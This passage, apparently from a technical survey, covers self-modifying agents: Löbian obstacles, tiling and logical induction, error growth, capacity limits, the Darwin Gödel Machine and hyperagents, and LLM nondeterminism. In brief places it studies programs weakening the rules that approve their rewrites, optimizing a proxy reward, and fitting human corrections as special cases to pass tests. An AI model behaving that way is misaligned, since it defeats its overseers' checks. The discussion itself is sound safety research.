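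MIRI's *New report* (2015) uses the name *Vingean principle*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for the idea that an agent must reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms. An agent that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue in the report that ordinary expected utility maximisation does not reflect this principle. The realistic agent's formula from the previous section has this problem, because V(π′) depends on what the successor would do after every possible history.

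*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that in one model based on formal logic, an agent can fail to justify even obviously safe rewrites. For example, the dispatcher might be unable to justify replacing itself with its own code plus a comment. Any designer would expect some safe rewrites to have no proof, but failing on rewrites this simple is a more serious obstacle.

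A program doesn't avoid the problem by refusing to rewrite itself, because its future decisions will also rely on proofs. *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a sequence of agents that all use the same formal system. Each can continue, quit or explode, and continuing hands the choice to the next agent. Continuing is best if none of the later agents would explode. But the next agent would explode if the system proved that exploding had the highest utility. An inconsistent system would prove this, because it proves everything. Since the system can't prove its own consistency, the first agent can't rule out that the next one will explode. It therefore quits, even though the whole sequence could have continued safely.

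A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed, so the limits of real computers don't remove the difficulty by themselves.

### Weaker systems and an unknown number

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can't prove that whatever it proves is true, but it can prove this about a weaker system. Let S₀ be a basic system, S₁ be S₀ plus "whatever S₀ proves is true", S₂ be S₁ plus "whatever S₁ proves is true", and so on. A dispatcher that uses S₃ can approve a successor that uses S₂, because S₃ includes the premise needed for line 2, that whatever S₂ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses S₁, which can approve one that uses S₀. The program that uses S₀ can't approve a successor in the same way, because the list has no weaker system for the successor to use.

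A dispatcher that starts with S₁₀₀ and rewrites itself once a day can therefore do so for only 100 days. Starting with a higher number only delays the end. Logicians can extend the list past the ordinary numbers with infinite ordinals, but any series of steps down from an ordinal is still finite. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, so a program meant to get better at judging rewrites may fail to recognise an improvement that its predecessor would have accepted.

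Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's remedy, *parametric polymorphism*, replaces the number of the system with an unknown number κ. Roughly, the system includes the axiom "if κ is greater than 0, whatever this system proves about κ is true of κ − 1". Because κ has no stated value, the parent and its successor can use the same axioms. The parent trusts the successor's proofs with κ − 1 in place of κ, and the successor trusts the next program in the same way. No generation's system is visibly weaker than the one before it.

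The drawback is that the guarantee depends on κ. If we read κ as 100, the proofs cover only about the first 100 handovers. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that such an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always approve a successor like itself. So no program in the chain can find out whether κ is large enough, or refuse to build a successor because κ is too small.

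How much this matters depends on the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step and one rewrite per step, the steps after the first 100 can contribute at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.003%, of the greatest possible total, so a designer could reasonably ignore them. But if the goal is that no drone ever flies over the school, a flight after the 101st rewrite violates it just as much as a flight after the first.

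In these results, the agent also either achieves its goal or fails. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* calls the next step up a *meliorizer*, an agent that looks for an improvement on some fallback policy. The Gödel machine resembles a meliorizer, since its fallback is to leave its code alone and keep searching. A maximiser would have to find the best strategy of all, which the paper considers untenable.

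Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented some of this reasoning in HOL, a system of higher-order logic that people use to write and check proofs by computer. They described a copy of the logic inside HOL and produced theorems that connect statements in the copy with the corresponding statements outside. This lets a user move from "the copy proves φ" to φ. They extended the method to *model polymorphism*, which lets a user apply this kind of reasoning repeatedly to verify a system that modifies itself. People would still have to describe the program and its environment in HOL.

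### The procrastination paradox

A designer might try to let every program in an endless chain trust the next one completely. Suppose the dispatcher must press a button, but it doesn't matter when. Each day's program may leave the button alone if it can prove that a later program will press it.

The first program reasons that tomorrow's program will leave the button unpressed only if it has proved that someone will press it later, and that whatever tomorrow's program proves is true. It concludes that tomorrow's program or a later one will press the button, so it leaves the button unpressed. Every later program uses the same argument, so none of them ever presses the button, even though each has proved that a later one will.

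This is the *procrastination paradox*. The error is worse than that of Demski's agent, which could also put off pressing its button forever, because this program's error comes with a supposed proof. Fallenstein and Soares use the paradox to show that, in their model, naive ways of giving a program enough trust in its successors can let it reason incorrectly and put off an important task forever, while other naive approaches run into the Löbian obstacle.

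A deadline fixes this example. If someone must press the button by day 30, the program on day 30 can't pass the job on. Discounting can also help. Suppose pressing the button is worth 10 on the first day and loses a tenth of its value each day. If the program must do at least as well as it would by pressing now, it can't wait, because a press tomorrow is worth only 9. But some goals don't lose value with time, and adding a discount to make the proof work changes those goals.

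### Replacing proof with probability

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff roughly extended their results to uncertain environments and expected utility, but left open which basic decision criterion a probabilistic self-modifying agent should use. The probabilistic case matters most for utility functions, because an agent rarely knows for certain what a rewrite will achieve.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduced an approach by Paul Christiano that lets a system have accurate, though not perfectly precise, beliefs about its own probabilities. Consider the sentence "my probability for this sentence is less than 0.5". If the system gave it 0.4 and knew this, it would know that the sentence was true and should give it 1. If it gave it 0.6 and knew this, it should give it 0. Christiano's system gives it exactly 0.5. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any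 closer limits around 0.5, but it isn't certain whether the probability is below 0.5. This uncertainty avoids the contradiction. However, no computer can run the system in full.

*Logical induction*, introduced by Scott Garrabrant and co-authors in 2016, is an algorithm that a computer could run in principle. It treats probabilities as prices in a market for statements, including unproved mathematical ones. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

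Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 0.2, for digits so far along that no trader can calculate them in time. If about a tenth of those digits are 7s, as seems to be the case, a trader who sells one share for each of 1,000 digits collects 200 and pays out about 100. The trader could repeat this forever, so the market has to move its price towards 0.1, and in this sense its beliefs become calibrated. The market also learns to trust its later beliefs. On average, and in the long run, if it expects to give a statement a probability of 0.9 later, it already treats that as good evidence that the statement is 90% likely.

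A dispatcher with beliefs like these could expect routes that its successor rates 99% safe to be about 99% safe. It would not need to prove that its successor's conclusions are true.

However, logical induction's guarantees apply in the long run, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that its early beliefs can be almost anything. A dispatcher might destroy itself with a rewrite before its beliefs became reliable. Calibrated beliefs also don't determine how to choose actions. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* sets out conditions for an expected-utility maximiser to approve successors like itself, and notes that a logical inductor meets some of them in the limit, but warns that its proof may have serious problems. Another post in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* collection is titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

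### Progress on the probabilistic case

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removed an obstacle but did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. Demski and colleagues start from his observation and sketch proofs that some do. By their definition, an agent at one moment *trusts* an agent at a later moment if, given a particular set of possible modifications, the earlier agent does not prefer to modify the later one.

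The agents use *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. It recommends the action you would have wanted to commit to before you knew which situation you would be in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks you for $10 if the coin lands heads, and if the coin lands tails, it gives you $100 provided you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the expected value of a policy of paying is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once you know the coin landed heads, though, paying loses $10. An agent that reconsiders at that point refuses to pay, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays, whereas an updateless agent pays without a rewrite.

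In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at the start. If the world responds only to outward behaviour, a fixed policy can do as well as any policy that includes rewrites, as it could for the realistic agent. In that case, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and never has to trust a later self. This approach also conflicts with the Vingean principle.

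In the other version, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on each of two tries. It knows which try it is on, but on the second it doesn't remember what it pressed on the first. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. If on each try it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other, then it expects 0.8 × $5 = $4 from red and 0.2 × $10 = $2 from green. It therefore presses red both times and earns $5, when a rewrite that forced it to press green would have earned it $10.

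Demski and colleagues' main theorem sets such problems aside and assumes that each rewrite fixes the response to only one observation. Suppose the dispatcher could install a rule that makes it send the van whenever it is windy. The argument that it gains nothing runs roughly as follows:

1. Installing the rule is worth the same as already being sure to send the van in wind, if the world doesn't punish or reward the rule itself.
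2. That is worth no more than taking the best action in wind, whatever it is.
3. The dispatcher knows that it will choose in wind by looking for the best action, and expects that choice to be as good as the best action.
4. So installing the rule is worth no more than leaving the later choice open.

This result fits the Vingean principle much better because the dispatcher doesn't need to know in advance whether it will send the van or the drone. The weak point is line 3, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. An agent with limited time to think can't generally expect to know that.

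The theorem also doesn't cover most of the rewrites people worry about, because replacing a whole program changes its response to a vast number of observations rather than one. Demski and colleagues expect to be able to relax this restriction, but think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

Since 2013, the probabilistic case has moved from an open question to proof sketches for idealised agents. Demski and colleagues call their results preliminary, and conjecture that a modified form of logical induction could support a more realistic theorem. They list several problems to solve first, including how to define an observation for an agent whose beliefs change because it has thought for longer. I don't think an engineer could yet use these results to certify a program.

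### Would a real program act on proofs?

One objection to much of this work is that real systems won't wait for a proof before acting. An engineer who can't describe how a city's traffic behaves can't give a dispatcher the axioms it would need. Schmidhuber replies that proofs can be about probabilities and expected rewards, and that the machine can start from loose assumptions about its environment. That answers the worry about uncertainty, but loose assumptions also make useful theorems harder to prove. He adds that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either. I find this unconvincing, since engineers regularly install updates they have tested but not proved to be improvements.

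MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but argues that proof was the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor and might lead to insights that apply to more realistic methods. The work on probability gives this argument some support, because it addresses the same question of trusting a successor without requiring proof.

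Something close to proof also has practical value when a program rewrites itself many times. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 of the rewrites that pass review does harm. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 accepted rewrites does harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A mistake that the designers can undo may not matter much, but a rewrite that damages the review itself makes later mistakes more likely.

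A program can use proofs without searching for them the way the Gödel machine does. In a 2026 paper, Amin describes self-modifying systems in which a *proposer* suggests a change and supplies evidence for it, and a mechanical *gate* decides whether to accept it. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search procedure, and the gate can be a proof kernel, a small program that checks each step of a proof. The proposer does the difficult work but doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof.

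If the designers fix the gate permanently, the system never has to prove that the gate is trustworthy, since they have already decided to trust it. But the system then can't improve its own gate, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite its proof searcher along with everything else. If someone proposes replacing the gate with another that accepts proofs in the same formal system, Löb's theorem is again an obstacle to proving that everything the new gate accepts is true.

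## Accepting rewrites on limited reasoning and limited data

A program that can't prove that a rewrite is an improvement has to estimate whether it is, and its estimates will sometimes be slightly wrong. Everitt and colleagues' proof that a realistic agent's rewrites do no harm doesn't cover such errors, because it assumes the agent rejects any option that is even slightly worse than another. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) found that if the agent will settle for an option slightly worse than the best, the resulting loss can grow exponentially over time.

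### Small errors of reasoning

Tětek and colleagues keep the rest of the model, including the assumption that the world does not react to the program's code. They consider four ways in which a program can be imperfect:

- Its choices fall short of the best expected utility by up to ε.
- Its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- Its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to ε.
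- It discounts the future too heavily.

Losses can grow only through errors of choice. Suppose the parcel dispatcher can earn up to 1 at each step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so its expected discounted total is at most 10. It accepts any plan that comes within 0.1 of the best. One such plan is to work perfectly for 44 steps and do nothing useful after that. The dispatcher could carry out this plan through a chain of successors, each of which installs the next.

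| When we judge the plan | Useful steps left | Future utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 44 | 0.097 |
| Step 23 | 22 | 0.98 |
| Step 45 | 0 | 10 |

At step 1 the loss is within the tolerance, so the dispatcher accepts the plan. By step 2 the loss has grown to 0.108, and a program that applied the same tolerance again would abandon the plan. But by then the dispatcher has replaced itself with code that doesn't make the check.

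The expected loss at step *t* is at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹, where γ is the discount factor, because a loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ at the start, where it can be no more than ε. The loss also cannot exceed the greatest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). The bound ε/γᵗ⁻¹ grows by about 11% per step when γ is 0.9 and doubles each step when γ is 0.5.

The bound also limits only the average loss. A rewrite might ruin the dispatcher from step 2 onwards, but only after an observation that has a 1% chance of occurring. The average loss is then 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, so the dispatcher could accept this rewrite too.

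Errors of knowledge are less dangerous in this model. If the dispatcher always chooses perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 a step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and this limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. The error doesn't grow because the dispatcher keeps rejecting any rewrite that looks worse by that function. An error of 0.01 in its predictions can cause a larger loss, up to about 1.65, but that limit doesn't grow either.

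How much the exponential result matters depends on why the program discounts. Measured by the dispatcher's utility function at the start, the loss is less than 0.1, and a designer who cares that little about step 45 has no reason to object. But designers often add a discount only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they would care a great deal if the program stopped working.

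Tětek and colleagues stress that this is a worst case and that some programs with such errors will do better. They also assume that nobody can correct the program. Without correction, they expect losses to grow exponentially over long periods in many realistic models too, though they haven't verified this. Telling the program that it is fallible would not necessarily help, because its reasoning about its fallibility would contain errors of the same size.

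### Too many reachable versions for the data

A program can reason well and still accept a bad rewrite because it has tested the rewrite on too few examples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study this problem for programs that learn to predict labels, such as "on time" or "late". They divide what such a program can change about itself into five parts:

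- the learning procedure, such as how large its adjustments are
- the range of functions it can represent
- the architecture, meaning how information flows between its components
- the hardware and memory it runs on
- the rule by which it proposes and approves changes

They ask when the program keeps a guarantee that ordinary learning programs can have, which is that, given enough examples, the program will probably get close to the best function available to it, whatever process generates the examples. For a fixed set of functions, this depends on the set's *VC dimension*, a measure of capacity named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "late if the wind is above some speed" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any one parcel either way, but no such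 rule labels a calm-weather parcel "late" and a windy-weather parcel "on time".

Wang and colleagues take a program that rewrites itself and collect into one set the functions from every version it could reach under its own rule for accepting rewrites. Their main theorem is that the guarantee still holds if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. The short proof applies classical results to the set. A standard formula gives a sufficient number of examples if the dimension is finite, but if it is infinite, no number is enough for every possible source of data.

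Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough. A version that contains a single function has a VC dimension of 0, but a program that can switch between infinitely many such versions may be able to reach a function for every possible labelling.

In the main example, a program classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial, and it may raise the polynomial's degree by 1 whenever its measured utility would increase. A polynomial of degree *d* can change sign at most *d* times, and the class of such classifiers has VC dimension *d* + 1.

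Suppose the input is the wind speed, scaled from −1 for calm to 1 for a storm, and a positive result predicts that a drone will be on time. Drones are on time with probability 3/4 when the input is below 0 and 1/4 when it is above. The program has records of eight deliveries at evenly spaced wind speeds. From calmest to windiest, the deliveries were late, on time, on time, on time, late, late, late, and on time.

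| Degree | VC dimension | Correct on the eight records | Expected accuracy on new deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 69% |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 62.5% |

Every increase in degree raises the measured score, but each increase beyond degree 1 makes the predictions worse, because the polynomial bends to fit the two unusual deliveries at the ends. For example, the cubic *x*³ − 0.5625*x* gets all eight records right but predicts that drones will be late in the calmest weather.

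With only eight records, a program rewarded only for fit would stop at degree 3. More records bring more exceptions, so fitting 800 deliveries exactly would take a degree of about 300, and no fixed degree would be enough forever. Wang and colleagues prove that capacity *must* grow without limit, but under the stronger assumption that the program's utility function contains an explicit bonus for capacity. Unlimited growth is therefore a risk, not a certainty, for a program rewarded only for fit.

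Changes to the other parts matter mostly through their effect on the set of functions. A new learning procedure can't restore the guarantee if the capacity is already infinite. Moving to new hardware usually makes no difference, but a program can lose the guarantee if the new machine has a fixed number of memory states. Such a machine can't learn even a simple threshold rule if the threshold can be any whole number, because it can't store every whole number.

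### The two-gate rule

As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose that a program accept a rewrite only if it passes two checks:

- A validation margin: on examples kept aside from training, the new version's error rate is lower than the old one's by at least 2*v* + τ. Here *v* is the most by which a measured error rate is likely to differ from the true one, and τ is the improvement that the designer demands.
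- A capacity cap: all the new version's functions belong to a set that the designer fixed beforehand, whose VC dimension is at most some number K.

Suppose *v* is 0.03, τ is 0.01 and the old version's measured error rate is 0.30. The new version's measured error rate then has to be 0.23 or lower. The old version's true error rate is at least 0.27 and the new one's is at most 0.26, so the rewrite lowers the true error rate by at least 0.01. Since every accepted rewrite does this, a program that starts with an error rate of 0.5 and can't get below 0.25 with the functions it is allowed can make at most 25 rewrites.

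The margin *v* has to hold for every function the program might try, so it depends on the cap. If *v* does hold for all of them, the designer can use the same validation examples for every rewrite, but this requires many examples. Ignoring a constant factor, bringing *v* down to 0.03 with a cap of 20 and 95% confidence would take about 26,000 deliveries.

The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. A dispatcher that stops using drones in high wind will collect no more records of such flights, so its own decisions break the assumption. Engineers would also need a way to bound the capacity of everything a coding program could turn itself into, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open problem. A rewrite that fails the capacity check may still be good, since large neural networks often predict well with far more capacity than these bounds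 would allow.

The gates also need protection, because a program that can edit the rule that approves its rewrites may gain measured utility by weakening the rule. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to the rule to preserve the cap. They don't claim to have fully solved the problem.

A later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), extends the argument to human corrections. A program whose capacity is too large for the number of corrections it receives can fit each one as a special case, as the cubic did with the two unusual deliveries. It would then pass a test on those cases while its general behaviour stayed the same.

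### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system that accepts rewrites on test results has neither a capacity cap nor a validation margin. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a program that edits its own code to become better at programming. It replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with coding tests. The program consists of Python code wrapped around a large language model, and it can change the code (its tools, prompts and procedures) but not the model. Each round has three steps:

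1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours versions with high scores and few offspring, but every version has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tries the new version on 10 coding tasks. If the version can still edit code, the system tests it on more tasks and adds it to the archive. Otherwise it discards it.

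A new version doesn't have to beat its parent. In one run, the best program's ancestors included two versions, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. The two-gate rule would have rejected both.

After 80 rounds, the best program solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems in Python, while the original solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the rewrites were ordinary engineering changes. One let the program replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and another made it attempt a task several times and choose the best attempt.

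Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with one part disabled at a time. When the original program wrote every new version, so that improvements never affected the program doing the rewriting, progress soon levelled off. When they removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, a single bad rewrite made later progress harder. The full system did better than both on each benchmark.

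Because the system picks the best of many versions, some of its measured gain could be luck. If 80 versions each solved 40% of tasks in the long run, and each took a separate 60-task test, the best score would be about 55% on average. The Polyglot results fit this pattern. The best program scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original program scored about 14% on both, so the full benchmark was probably not much harder.

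However, most of the gain was real. The program that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's 14.2%, although its search had not used Polyglot. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, against 19.0% for the original code with the same model. The program that had evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

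### Its successors

A version's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber helped to design, therefore guides its search with a different measure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure as covering a version's whole *clade*, the biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants. For example, a version that scores 30% but has descendants that reach 50% could be a better parent than one that scores 40% and whose descendants never exceed that. This brings the system closer to the original Gödel machine, whose estimate of a rewrite includes everything that follows from it. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a program with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine.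 A real system has to estimate the value from the descendants it has already produced.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, address a different limitation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that turns test results into instructions for the next rewrite is fixed, and its designers wrote it for coding. A hyperagent can rewrite this step too. On Polyglot it made gains similar to those of the earlier system, from 8.4% to 26.7%. The larger differences came on two other tasks, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot:

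| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the rewriting step fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

These are medians over five runs, and the difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted system is not statistically significant. The zeros for paper review are also misleading because the original program didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 came from learning the format. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting the rewriting step helps and that the benefit carries over to new tasks, but they don't claim to have shown that improvement speeds itself up.

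### What counts as utility in these systems

The program doesn't need to hold a utility function in any of these experiments. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as using benchmark evaluation where the original machine required a proof that utility would improve. Code outside the program calculates the score, and the program can't edit that code. Unlike the chess program, it therefore never has to choose whether to replace its utility function. Once people have picked the version they want, they can run it without calculating a score.

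The robot task shows that the best program for a goal may even optimize for something else. The goal was to get the robot's torso as high as possible. A reward function that measured only height scored 0.348. The hyperagents' reward functions scored higher on the same measure, and they almost always taught the robot to jump, when it could easily have learned only to stand tall.

The score is a useful stand-in for utility only if gains on the test carry over to the work people want done. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions for part of this. A *harness* is everything these systems rewrite around the language model, such as prompts, code and tools. Rewrites usually respond to failures, so a new harness might fix the failed tasks but break others that used to succeed.

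Let Z be the proportion of users' tasks that the present program fails. Let λ be the least that the rewrite adds to the overall average reward through those tasks, and δ the most by which rewards on the other tasks change, on average and in either direction. The rewrite is certain to raise the expected reward if:

λ > (1 − Z) × δ

Suppose the dispatcher fails 30% of its tasks, and a rewrite raises the reward on those by 0.4 on average, so λ is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If rewards on the other tasks change by 0.1 on average, the loss is at most 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the overall gain is at least 0.05. If they change by 0.2, the loss could be as large as 0.14, and an overall gain is no longer guaranteed. The rewrite might still be an improvement, since some of those changes could be increases.

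In practice, a designer has to estimate these quantities from a sample. Cai and colleagues also call their acceptance rule "Two-Gate", but it limits how much a rewrite can change successful tasks instead of limiting capacity. It requires the gain to exceed the possible loss after allowing for sampling errors. If the errors are at most 0.01 in λ and 0.02 in each of the other two quantities, the guaranteed gain falls from 0.05 to (0.12 − 0.01) − 0.72 × 0.12, or about 0.024. These guaranteed gains add up over successive rewrites. The sample has to come from the tasks users bring, and the guarantee shrinks if the mix of tasks changes.

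Above a certain expected reward, a rule this cautious can't approve even a real improvement. For a program that fails 10% of its tasks, with δ set at 0.05 and a total allowance of 0.03 for errors, that ceiling is 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.925. Cai and colleagues raise the ceiling with another rule, which measures how much a rewrite actually loses on the successful tasks instead of counting every change as a possible loss.

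Their theory takes the reward as given, so it doesn't guarantee that a higher reward means more of what the designer intended. To link the two, suppose also that the reward for any output is within 0.01 of the utility the designer would have assigned to it. A rise of 0.05 in expected reward then means a rise of at least 0.05 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.03 in intended utility. We subtract the 0.02 only once, however many rewrites there are, because it depends only on the original and final programs. This matches Tětek and colleagues' finding that a fixed error in the utility function doesn't grow.

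However, the limit of 0.01 has to hold for the rewritten program's outputs as well as the original's, and some edits can raise the score without improving the behaviour. A designer who had checked the reward on the original program's outputs would need to check it again on the final version's.

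## Describing a program that acts at random

The function that gives 1 to whatever a program does works only if the program takes one definite action after each history. The language models inside the self-rewriting systems from the previous section usually don't, because they pick their words partly at random. People call such programs non-deterministic, but they also use the word for two quite different things.

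### Meanings of "non-deterministic"

Some programs use random bits to choose actions, which gives them a stochastic policy. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, define this strictly to mean that no deterministic algorithm computes the program's choices, and that the same program can act differently if run twice in the same environment. Most software doesn't meet this definition because it uses *pseudorandom* numbers, which a fixed formula calculates from a starting number called the seed. A program with the same seed and inputs repeats itself exactly.

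In complexity theory, which classifies problems by how hard they are, a "nondeterministic" machine is an imaginary one that can have several permitted next steps at once. It answers yes if at least one sequence of permitted steps ends in yes. For example, to decide whether a van can visit 50 addresses in under 100 km, the machine writes down a route and adds up the distances, and it answers yes if any route it could have written is short enough. Its steps have no probabilities, so it has no stochastic policy. A real computer can imitate it by trying one route after another, but the program that does this is an ordinary deterministic one.

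The word can also refer to variation that nobody intended. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the software picks among the tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, so the same prompt should always give the same text. Thinking Machines Lab (2025) tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by giving the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and 8 gave it as "New York City".

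The cause is that computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one ranks first.

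Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. The change slows the software. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two versions of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another system for running language models, builds on this work.

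The server gives the same outputs whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests, so the program has a deterministic policy if we count the other users' requests as part of the history. A single user can't see those requests and has to describe the program with probabilities. But these probabilities depend on how busy the server is, so the 8 in 1,000 might be different an hour later.

### Utility does not determine the frequencies

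Suppose a program reaches a fork and goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. The utility function built from its behaviour should give 1 to the action the program takes, but the program could take either action.

We could try giving left a utility of 0.7 and right a utility of 0.3. The program's expected utility is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it always went left, it would get 0.7, so it isn't maximising this function. Other numbers don't help. If the program goes left with probability *p*, its expected utility is:

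*p* × U(left) + (1 − *p*) × U(right) = U(right) + *p* × [U(left) − U(right)]

The expected utility is linear in *p*, so the best choice is *p* = 1 if left has the higher utility and *p* = 0 if right does. If their utilities are equal, every value of *p* is equally good. So no choice of utilities makes *p* = 0.7 better than both 0.6 and 0.8.

The best we can do is give 1 to every action that the program sometimes takes and 0 to every action it never takes. The program then maximises the function, and we learn that it never stops or turns back at the fork. But we don't learn how often it takes each path, because a program that goes left one time in a hundred gets the same function.

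A utility function that scores whole histories doesn't avoid this problem. It can refer to frequencies directly, but rewarding a frequency favours a program that counts over one that chooses at random. Suppose the program passes ten forks, and the utility is 1 if it goes left at exactly seven of them and 0 otherwise. A program that goes left with probability 0.7 at each fork succeeds only about 27% of the time, while one that goes left at the first seven forks and right at the last three always succeeds.

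### The random tape

One repair is to treat the random digits as another input. We can imagine a long string of them written on a tape. At each fork, the program reads the next digit and goes left on 0 to 6 and right on 7 to 9. Its action is then a fixed function of its history and the tape, so we can again build a utility function from its behaviour, assigning 1 to the action the program takes on that digit and 0 to any other.

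This function has the same weakness as before, because it repeats the policy and adds nothing. It is also less certain than it was for a deterministic program. A program that goes right on 0 to 2 and left on 3 to 9 has the same frequencies but a different function, and nobody can tell the two programs apart without seeing the tape. With a pseudorandom program, an engineer can record the seed and work out the digits. With a physical source of randomness, the engineer has to record the digits themselves. (Programs that share entangled quantum devices can behave in ways that no shared tape reproduces.)

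The tape is more useful for showing what a random program is. With two forks, our program goes left twice with probability 0.49, left then right with probability 0.21, right then left with probability 0.21, and right twice with probability 0.09. We can think of it as picking one of these four deterministic plans before it starts. Its expected utility is the weighted average of theirs, and an average can't exceed its largest value, so at least one plan does at least as well as the random program.

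### A distribution over utility functions

Another repair is to suppose that the program draws a utility function at random, then takes the action with the highest utility under that function. With probability 0.7 it draws a function that ranks left above right, and with probability 0.3 it draws one that ranks right above left. H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak set out this approach in 1960.

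With only two options, some distribution over utility functions fits any frequencies, so we can test the description only by changing which options are available. Suppose the program has been choosing between left and right, and we open a third road straight ahead. Any utility function that ranks left first among the three roads also ranks it above right when there are only two. So if the program draws from the same distribution as before, the new road can't make it go left more often. If it went left 70% of the time before and 80% after, no single distribution over utility functions describes its behavior in both cases.

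Suppose instead that the program now goes left 50% of the time, down from 70%. The lost 20 percentage points must come from functions that rank straight ahead first, left second and right third, so that ranking has a probability of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. In the case where left rose to 80%, the same calculation gives 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, which can't be a probability. In general, the choice frequencies let us calculate how often an option ranks just below a given group of options and above all the rest. In 1978 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that a distribution over utility functions that produces the frequencies exists exactly when none of these numbers is negative. For three options, it is enough to check that adding an option never raises another's probability. For four or more, that check is necessary but not sufficient.

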